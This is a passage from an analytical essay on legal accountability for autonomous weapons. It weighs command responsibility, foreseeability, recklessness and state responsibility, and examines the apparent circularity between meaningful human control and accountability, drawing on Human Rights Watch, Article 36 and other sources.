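Roff and Moyes replied that much of the difficulty comes from treating weapons as agents when they are tools. If the munition is a tool, there is no reason to look for a crime committed by a robot. The commander is accountable for her own decision to use it, and her subordinates are the human crew. Human Rights Watch had considered the comparison with tools and thought it "does not change the analysis", since a person using a tool is still unlikely to have foreseen the civilian deaths.

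The disagreement therefore depends on what the commander could foresee. Suppose she has read the trial report and has surveillance pictures that show nine lorries for every armoured vehicle. The munition then has about a 79 per cent chance of hitting a lorry. She could hardly claim that she did not foresee this, and Human Rights Watch itself counts knowingly launching a disproportionate attack as a war crime. If nobody gave her the report, her defence is much stronger.

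Under command responsibility, superiors are not liable for negligently failing to find something out unless they have already received alarming information. A commander who applied the same logic to her weapons would be safer from liability if she didn't ask about the lorries. A reviewer can counter this incentive by requiring commanders to sign for the trial results before they may use the weapon. The signature would make it harder for them to plead ignorance, though it would not prove that they understood the results.

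Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can be criminally responsible if she knows that a weapon is erratic and takes the risk of using it. The ICRC and Kwik thought that such recklessness could make her responsible. Roff and Moyes, citing the legal scholar Jens Ohlin, wrote that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness during hostilities. A state could settle this for its own forces by making such recklessness an offence in national law before it buys the weapon, and a reviewer could check whether it had.

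Some cases would remain, such as Crootof's operator who does everything properly with a well-tested weapon that then fails. But nobody commits a crime when an ordinary missile's steering jams and it hits a house either. The gap is a special objection to autonomous weapons only if they make such cases much more common. Human Rights Watch could not show how common they would be because, by its own account, fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Its definition also excludes weapons over which a human has effective review and a veto, so its argument is more a reason to require control than evidence that controlled weapons leave a gap.

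Another reply is that the state is responsible in any case. Human Rights Watch concedes that this responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon, and that it may change how the state behaves. But holding a state responsible does not punish any individual. It also cannot serve as an advance check, because a state is responsible for every weapon its forces use, so every weapon would pass.

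### Control needs accountability, and accountability needs control

Article 36 (2016) made accountability part of control, while the law makes effective control a condition of command responsibility. A reviewer's task therefore seems circular, since each has to be established before the other. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots described accountability's dependence on control more broadly, telling the expert group that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

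Part of the circularity disappears because the legal test concerns a commander's control over people, while Article 36 was concerned with control over an attack. A ship's captain may have complete authority over a crew that fires a weapon none of them understands. If weapons are tools, a reviewer can therefore establish effective control over the crew without first deciding whether anyone controls the weapon. This is also the easiest way to read Article 36's 2017 question about whether a weapon and its procedures allow for command responsibility. But if the weapon itself counts as the subordinate, as in the comparison Human Rights Watch used, the reasoning becomes circular again, because effective control then means control over the weapon.

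"Accountability" also has two meanings. It can mean the outcome, in which a guilty person answers for an attack, or the arrangements that make that outcome possible. Article 36 asked for "structures of accountability", which can exist before an attack. A reviewer can check the list of names, the records and the applicable offences without knowing how much control anyone has. She can then judge the technology, the information and the time to act separately. This avoids circular reasoning as long as she tests the arrangements and does not try to predict a verdict.

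Roff and Moyes note that holding a commander liable for people outside her control would amount to strict liability. Strict liability would remove the need to prove control, but it could punish someone who had no means of preventing the harm.

Testing names and records has a similar danger. An armed force could log every strike perfectly and have an officer sign for each one, even if no officer had any idea what the weapon would hit. The force would pass the test, and the officers would take the blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini call one of their three human roles the "accountability attractor", but they want humans to fill the other two as well. A person who only attracts accountability is a scapegoat, so for every name on the list, a reviewer should also ask what that person would know before the strike and what they could still change.
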